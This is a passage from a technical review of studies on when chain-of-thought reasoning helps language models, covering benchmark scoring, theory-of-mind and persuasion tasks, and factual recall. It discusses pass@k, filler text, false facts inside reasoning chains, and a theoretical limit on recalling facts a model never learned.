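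23 / Σ 1/(*a*ᵢ + 1),

where the added 1 prevents division by zero. Low scores dominate the sum. GPT-4o's ordinary average is about 23 per cent, but its harmonic mean is only 6.0, mostly because it scored zero on two tasks and 0.5 on a third. DeepSeek-R1 got more questions right overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash (34.9 per cent against 23.9), yet its harmonic mean was lower, at 6.8 against 9.8.

o3-mini's harmonic mean was 44.8, and its four lowest scores were on captions, unfamiliar languages, sarcasm and sports. A model with the same scores on those four tasks and full marks on the other 19 would still get only 61. A harmonic mean well above 61 would therefore show that a newer model had improved on at least one of them, but not which. The results from early 2025 cannot show whether the strongest current models have caught up on these tasks, because much stronger models have since replaced the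 ones in the table.

### Switching reasoning on and off

A hybrid model, which can run with reasoning on or off, allows a cleaner comparison because its weights stay the same. But it may still write out steps with reasoning off. On the hard problems in *OptimalThinkingBench*, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,200 tokens with reasoning off and 13,900 with it on, so the comparison was mostly between ordinary written steps and much longer ones.

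The longer reasoning raised accuracy on those problems from 14.0 to 47.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 18.9 to 55.5 for Qwen3-235B and from 32.1 to 58.3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The problems were 11 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, propositional logic and bitwise arithmetic, plus competition mathematics. Aggarwal and colleagues kept only tasks on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it, so the selection guaranteed large gains and the results can't show how often reasoning helps across tasks. The puzzles also came from a pool of problems that a program could generate and check, which excluded sarcasm and humour.

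The benchmark's easy half includes 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects. Reasoning raised accuracy by 3.7 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and changed it by between −0.1 and +0.9 points for the four larger ones. Accuracy was already high, partly because Aggarwal and colleagues had kept only questions that another model answered correctly eight times out of eight. The models wrote more on subjects such as engineering than on history, but reasoning did not help significantly more on the subjects where they wrote more. They also wrote about 42 extra tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. How much they wrote seems to have depended partly on how a question looked rather than on how much reasoning it needed.

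Extra reasoning occasionally turned a right answer into a wrong one. One question was which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, and the expected answer was the ozone layer. That answer appeared early in the model's reasoning, but after a long passage about ozone being only part of the stratosphere, the model's final answer was "stratosphere". The reasoning contained the relevant facts, and the error lay in interpreting what the questioner meant.

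### Beliefs, feelings and persuasion

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in two Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. HiToM has questions about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes, in stories where some characters deceive others. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

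*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The model reads a post and one reply, then predicts the original poster's belief, emotion and intention, choosing from four options for each. In a separate task, it compares two replies and tries to pick the one that changed the poster's mind.

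In the first three rows of the table, the smaller model is Qwen3-8B and the larger is Qwen3-32B. In the remaining rows, they are the 35B and 397B versions of Qwen3.5.

| Task | Smaller model, off (%) | Smaller model, on (%) | Larger model, off (%) | Larger model, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM, nested beliefs | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO, conversations | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
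| ToMBench, varied mental states | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| Predicting a belief | 71.8 | 69.8 | 80.5 | 79.0 |
| Predicting an emotion | 35.8 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 48.8 |
| Predicting an intention | 73.8 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Picking the persuasive reply | 75.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

None of these 14 changes is close to the gains on hard puzzles, and nine are losses. Many are also too small to interpret. The persuasion rows are based on 400 questions for each mental state and 200 pairs of replies, and only two of their eight changes exceed two standard errors: the larger model's gain on emotions and the smaller model's loss on intentions. The scores of a third Qwen3.5 model, with 4 billion parameters, changed by no more than 2.5 points on any of the four tasks.

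The gain on emotions suggests that reasoning can help with intuitive judgements. Emotion was the hardest of the three states for every tested model to predict, and human annotators agreed least about it. Zamani and colleagues suggest that working through subtle cues helps when a feeling is only implied, whereas people state their beliefs more openly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

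HiToM needs separate treatment because it resembles tracking shuffled objects. The model has to record who saw or heard what and then update each character's beliefs. With reasoning mode off, ordinary CoT prompting raised Qwen3-32B's score from 52.5 to 64.7 per cent. However, the same model scored 58.6 per cent with reasoning off in the main comparison, so differences of several points may come from the set-up.

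More reasoning did not always improve scores further. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models fail on complex social questions. Truncated responses are another possible cause. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens.

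A follow-up experiment fits both explanations. When the team stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent, well above the 55.8 per cent it scored with reasoning off. Stopping early could have kept the model from abandoning a correct answer, or only ensured that it gave an answer at all. Until someone repeats the test with a much higher token limit, the decline is weak evidence of overthinking.

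Reasoning also changed which questions a model got right more than it changed the total. On the most deeply nested HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning on and 39 only with it off. McNemar's statistic is (49 − 39)/√88, or about 1.1, so the difference in totals could easily be noise. Always choosing the better mode for each question would have given 146 correct answers, compared with 107 with reasoning always on.

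### Formal tasks where reasoning did not help

Reasoning can also lower accuracy on tasks with exact answers. Using *SyntaxBench*, Larni and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy in palindrome recognition by 6.6 points. The test used 800 words and random strings, so the drop is far larger than chance would explain. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without reasoning on the tasks where its scores were nearly perfect. For DeepSeek-R1, the setting labelled "non-thinking" only stopped the software from recording the reasoning separately, so those results don't show how the model performs without reasoning.

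Nyandwi and colleagues found a similar result on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning in ordinary language. Reasoning models averaged 54.1 per cent, and models without reasoning training averaged 58.4. The reasoning models did better on competition mathematics, with 81.4 per cent against 74.3, and the two groups were level on the broad academic questions of MMLU Pro. On LogiQA2, the models without reasoning training skipped necessary steps in 34 per cent of responses, compared with 20 per cent for the reasoning models, but still reached more correct answers. Nyandwi and colleagues infer that quickly recognising an argument's structure helps on LogiQA2.

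That comparison is less controlled than turning reasoning on and off in the same model, because the two groups were separate models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Only two of the four pairs were close matches, with the same family and size. The models without reasoning training also received CoT prompts where the benchmark provided them. The four-point gap therefore suggests that long reasoning gave these small models no advantage over short written steps on LogiQA2, but it doesn't show how either would compare with direct answering.

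## Can reasoning help a model recall facts?

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact that is stored in its weights but that it fails to give when answering directly, though it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. A moderate amount of reasoning brings most of the benefit, and longer chains often lead to more wrong answers without more right ones.

Even this limited benefit is surprising, because written steps don't seem useful for recalling a single fact, such as the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. A model can't work out that year in stages, as it can with a series of swaps, or by comparing two facts, as in sports understanding.

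### One-step questions with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three hybrid models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set in which about 90 per cent of questions need only one step. Another 1,000 came from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The models had no search tool and answered each question up to 100 times with reasoning on and off.

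The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right once. Its pass@1 is 25 per cent. Three of the six possible pairs of answers include the right one, so pass@2 is 50 per cent, and pass@4 is 100. In general, if *c* of *n* answers are correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 shows how often the model can produce the right answer at all, however rarely.

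Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the difference often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of *k*. If reasoning had only raised the probability of answers the model was already likely to give, pass@k with and without reasoning should have converged as *k* grew. Breaking questions into steps doesn't explain the gains either, because questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not gain more than the others, although there were few of them.

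Lucky guesses can also raise pass@100, since a model that names a different recent year each time will eventually name the right one. The EntityQuestions templates reduce this risk because their answers are people and companies, which are hard to guess. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that, in models trained to reason, reasoning made repeated answers to the same question more consistently correct, which is further evidence against guessing.

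That paper also distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it lacks, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models stored 95 to 98 per cent of them but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts classed as not stored.

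A model counted as recalling a fact only if it correctly answered four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from rarely viewed pages and by 11 points for facts from popular ones.

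*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that, without any reasoning, supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of errors on longer answers in 16 open models. Random or incorrect first tokens did not help. A correct first token also narrows the choice of answers, so these figures may overstate how many facts the models had stored.

### Filler text and related facts

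Gekhman and colleagues tested how reasoning helps by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with reasoning turned off, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. The model did worse with a single copy of the sentence than with the repeated version, so the length of the filler mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode.

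With its own reasoning, the model scored about 28 and 57 per cent on nearly the same questions. Filler therefore produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, but it did worse than real reasoning when the team gave more weight to large values of *k*. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

One example is the Pennington question, which the model answered incorrectly (2019) with reasoning off and correctly (2018) with reasoning on, even though its reasoning only restated the question and planned a search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with long filler, but not with a single copy of the sentence.

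Wei and colleagues had found no benefit from a row of dots in 2022. The results probably differ because models trained to write long reasoning have learned to use the extra positions for computation. Fixed filler can't record an intermediate result, so it allows more parallel computation but not the serial steps that help on algorithmic tasks.

Real reasoning also contains facts related to the question. To isolate their effect, the team extracted these facts from each chain and removed any that restated the question or linked an answer to the question. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning turned off. These facts recovered most of the pass@k gain, and the model did much better with them than with filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, the facts alone worked as well as full reasoning and took far less text.

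For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The model still answered correctly when the team removed the statement about the tenth king from the list, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length instead. This example is close to counting along a list, so it is not a pure case of one recalled fact helping the model recall another.

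An answer could also remain in the list as one of several candidates, which might make it easier to pick. Removing every fact that mentioned the correct answer or the model's answer reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it. Related facts therefore seem to help recall directly, as they did with prompts that generate facts first.

### False facts in the chain

A model trying to recall related facts can also invent false ones. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a search tool and had it check each fact in its own earlier chains. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

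Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the team also compared chains for the same question. For each question, they plotted the accuracy of chains with a false fact against the accuracy of chains without one, then fitted a line through the points. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference. Sampling error in the accuracy without a false fact also lowers the slope, so the true effect may be smaller. The comparison makes difficulty alone a less likely explanation for the errors, but it does not prove that the false facts caused them.

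Choosing only reasoning chains whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. This suggests that developers could reward correct intermediate facts during training. The selection method is impractical for answering questions, since anyone with a search tool to check the facts could look up the answer itself.

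Reasoning can raise a model's overall accuracy on factual questions while making many of its right answers wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3-8B's answers to trivia questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning changed 11.7 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 7.5 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of about four percentage points. It corrected a quarter of the model's wrong answers and reversed a seventh of its right ones. The chains that led to these new errors often contained phrases such as "But wait". Random variation between answers could account for some of the changes in both directions.

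### Training a model to recall

If reasoning helps recall, models might do better when told to reason more carefully about facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models trained to reason. The table shows their percentage accuracy on trivia questions from TriviaQA and on competition mathematics.

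| Model | Trivia, reasoning off | Trivia, reasoning on | Trivia, on with cue | Mathematics, reasoning off | Mathematics, reasoning on | Mathematics, on with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 25.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8 | 91.5 | – | 90.4 | 91.6 |

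The cue raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It slightly lowered math accuracy for three models but raised GPT-5.2's by 1.2 points, which weakens the claim that only recall benefits. Turning on reasoning had a much larger effect than the cue, adding about 14 points on trivia for both GPT-OSS-20B and Olmo.

Olmo gained as much from reasoning on trivia as on mathematics, but this doesn't show that both benefit equally, because with reasoning off it may still have written out its working in its mathematics answers. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models and found that switching reasoning off usually removed visible reasoning before yes-or-no answers, but less reliably on open-ended questions.

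Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent on new trivia questions, from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on Natural Questions, and from 71.5 to 74.5 per cent on StrategyQA. The change on SimpleQA, from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, was not statistically significant.

After training, the chains of thought were slightly longer but not noticeably better reasoned. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model answered Abdul Hamid, while the trained model simply answered Rudyard Kipling. Training may have improved the model's first guess more than its reasoning.

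Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Reasoning* that training can improve recall without written reasoning. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give short answers, then tested them on facts that did not appear in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about ten points on average across three sets of questions, but not on SimpleQA. Chain-of-thought prompting without this training produced smaller, inconsistent gains.

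After training, the model recalled as many facts in one or two answers as it had in 16 or 32 before, though the advantage shrank as the number of answers approached 256. Training mostly made rare correct answers common. The trained model also recalled 6 to 13 per cent of the facts that had not appeared in any of 128 earlier answers, so a model can store a fact even when it is missing from that many answers.

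### Longer reasoning

Results for longer chains were much less encouraging. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on SimpleQA and two other question sets. They lengthened the reasoning by raising an effort setting, allowing more tokens, or adding "Wait" when a model would have stopped. In most prompts, they told the model to answer only if it was sure.

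Longer reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting and scored about the same. Gemini 2.5 models improved at first, mainly because the smallest token limits had cut off their reasoning. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of wrong answers rose by 25 points, and 95 per cent of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer.

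Longer reasoning may lead to wrong answers by making a model more confident in a guess. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B went from "maybe in 2005" to stating the date fairly confidently after inventing details that supported it. When longer reasoning reduced wrong answers, as it did for Grok-3 mini, it was mostly because the model declined to answer more often.

Zhao and colleagues also compared models with reasoning on and off, and their results look quite different. The table shows their SimpleQA results in per cent. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the share of attempted questions that the model got right. For the GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal reasoning setting.

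| Model | Right, off | Right, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Right if attempted, off | Right if attempted, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 45 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 | 15 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 | 5 | 10 |
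| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-5 improved in every respect. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose ten points, almost entirely because it attempted more questions, and the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. Attempting more questions could also have contributed to the results in *Thinking to Recall*, because pass@k scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

### Why reasoning can't supply a missing fact

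Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what reasoning can achieve without outside information. They considered facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Everything a model knows about such a fact comes from its training. Reasoning only processes that knowledge, so it can't add information about the answer.

Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and the trained model contains *I* bits of information about which one is right. One bit is enough to halve the number of candidates. However long the model reasons, its error rate is at least

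1 − (*I* + 1)/log₂ *m*.

With 1,024 candidates, log₂ *m* is 10. If the model has no information about the answer, it must be wrong at least 90 per cent of the time. With five bits of information, the minimum error rate is 40 per cent. With nine or more bits, the formula gives no minimum above zero, and reasoning may help the model find an answer it already contains.

The theorem can't predict how much reasoning a stored fact needs, or whether the model will guess or decline. Real facts are also less isolated than a stranger's birthday, since a name may hint at a nationality. Models can therefore sometimes infer a fact that they have not stored, which may explain some of the recoveries in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*

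More reasoning can help when the model can look facts up. On a set of hard research questions, it raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41 to 53 per cent when the model had a search tool. Without the tool, accuracy did not change, and the share of wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

Reasoning also doesn't reliably help a model recognize when there is nothing to recall. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Reasoning models often made up information at a higher rate than smaller general-purpose models. These were different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

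### Reconciling the results

The favourable studies mostly compared some reasoning with none, while the unfavourable one mainly compared long reasoning with short. Both results can hold for the same model. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's first 480 or so tokens of reasoning came with a 21-point gain. Raising its effort setting further added little or no accuracy and increased wrong answers by about nine points. Gains levelled off similarly in the filler experiment.

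The studies also differ in how many answers they count. A large gain in pass@100 shows that a model can recall more facts, but a user who asks once may still not get them. If a model gives the right answer five times in 100 and the same wrong answer 60 times, it succeeds on pass@100, but a single answer will probably be wrong. Taking the most common answer would not help in this case, and when Zhao and colleagues tried this method with up to 15 answers, accuracy barely changed for most models.

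Differences in stored knowledge probably explain much of the rest. Reasoning did not help the small Qwen3 models on SimpleQA, where they may have stored few of the facts, but it did help Qwen3-8B on easier trivia.

### Do chains fail on knowledge?

These results support the claim that written reasoning fails on knowledge-dependent questions when the model lacks the needed fact or the chain introduces a false one, but they rule out that it always fails on such questions.

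*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) also gives stronger evidence than the Self-Discover results that ordinary chains omit useful knowledge. The researchers tested eight models without reasoning training on PopQA, which covers lesser-known people and things, and on the meanings of medical codes. They used one prompt to get an ordinary explanation and another to make the model go through related facts first, for example by naming the chapter and range that contain a code.

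On PopQA, the eight models averaged 37 per cent with direct answering, 43 with ordinary CoT and 47 with the structured prompt. On medical codes, they averaged 50, 54 and 64 per cent respectively. The models had evidently stored relevant knowledge that they did not recall with ordinary CoT. But the structured prompt also gave them a search procedure, so the added facts may not account for all of the improvement.

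The earlier benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, may have shown so little gain partly because they list the possible answers, so a model only has to recognise the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. Multiple choice may therefore remove much of the difficulty that reasoning helps with. This can't be the whole explanation, because the medical-code questions were also multiple choice.

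Among the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the recall results apply most directly to sports understanding. They apply much less to ruin names and movie recommendation, where a few stored facts aren't enough to determine the answer.
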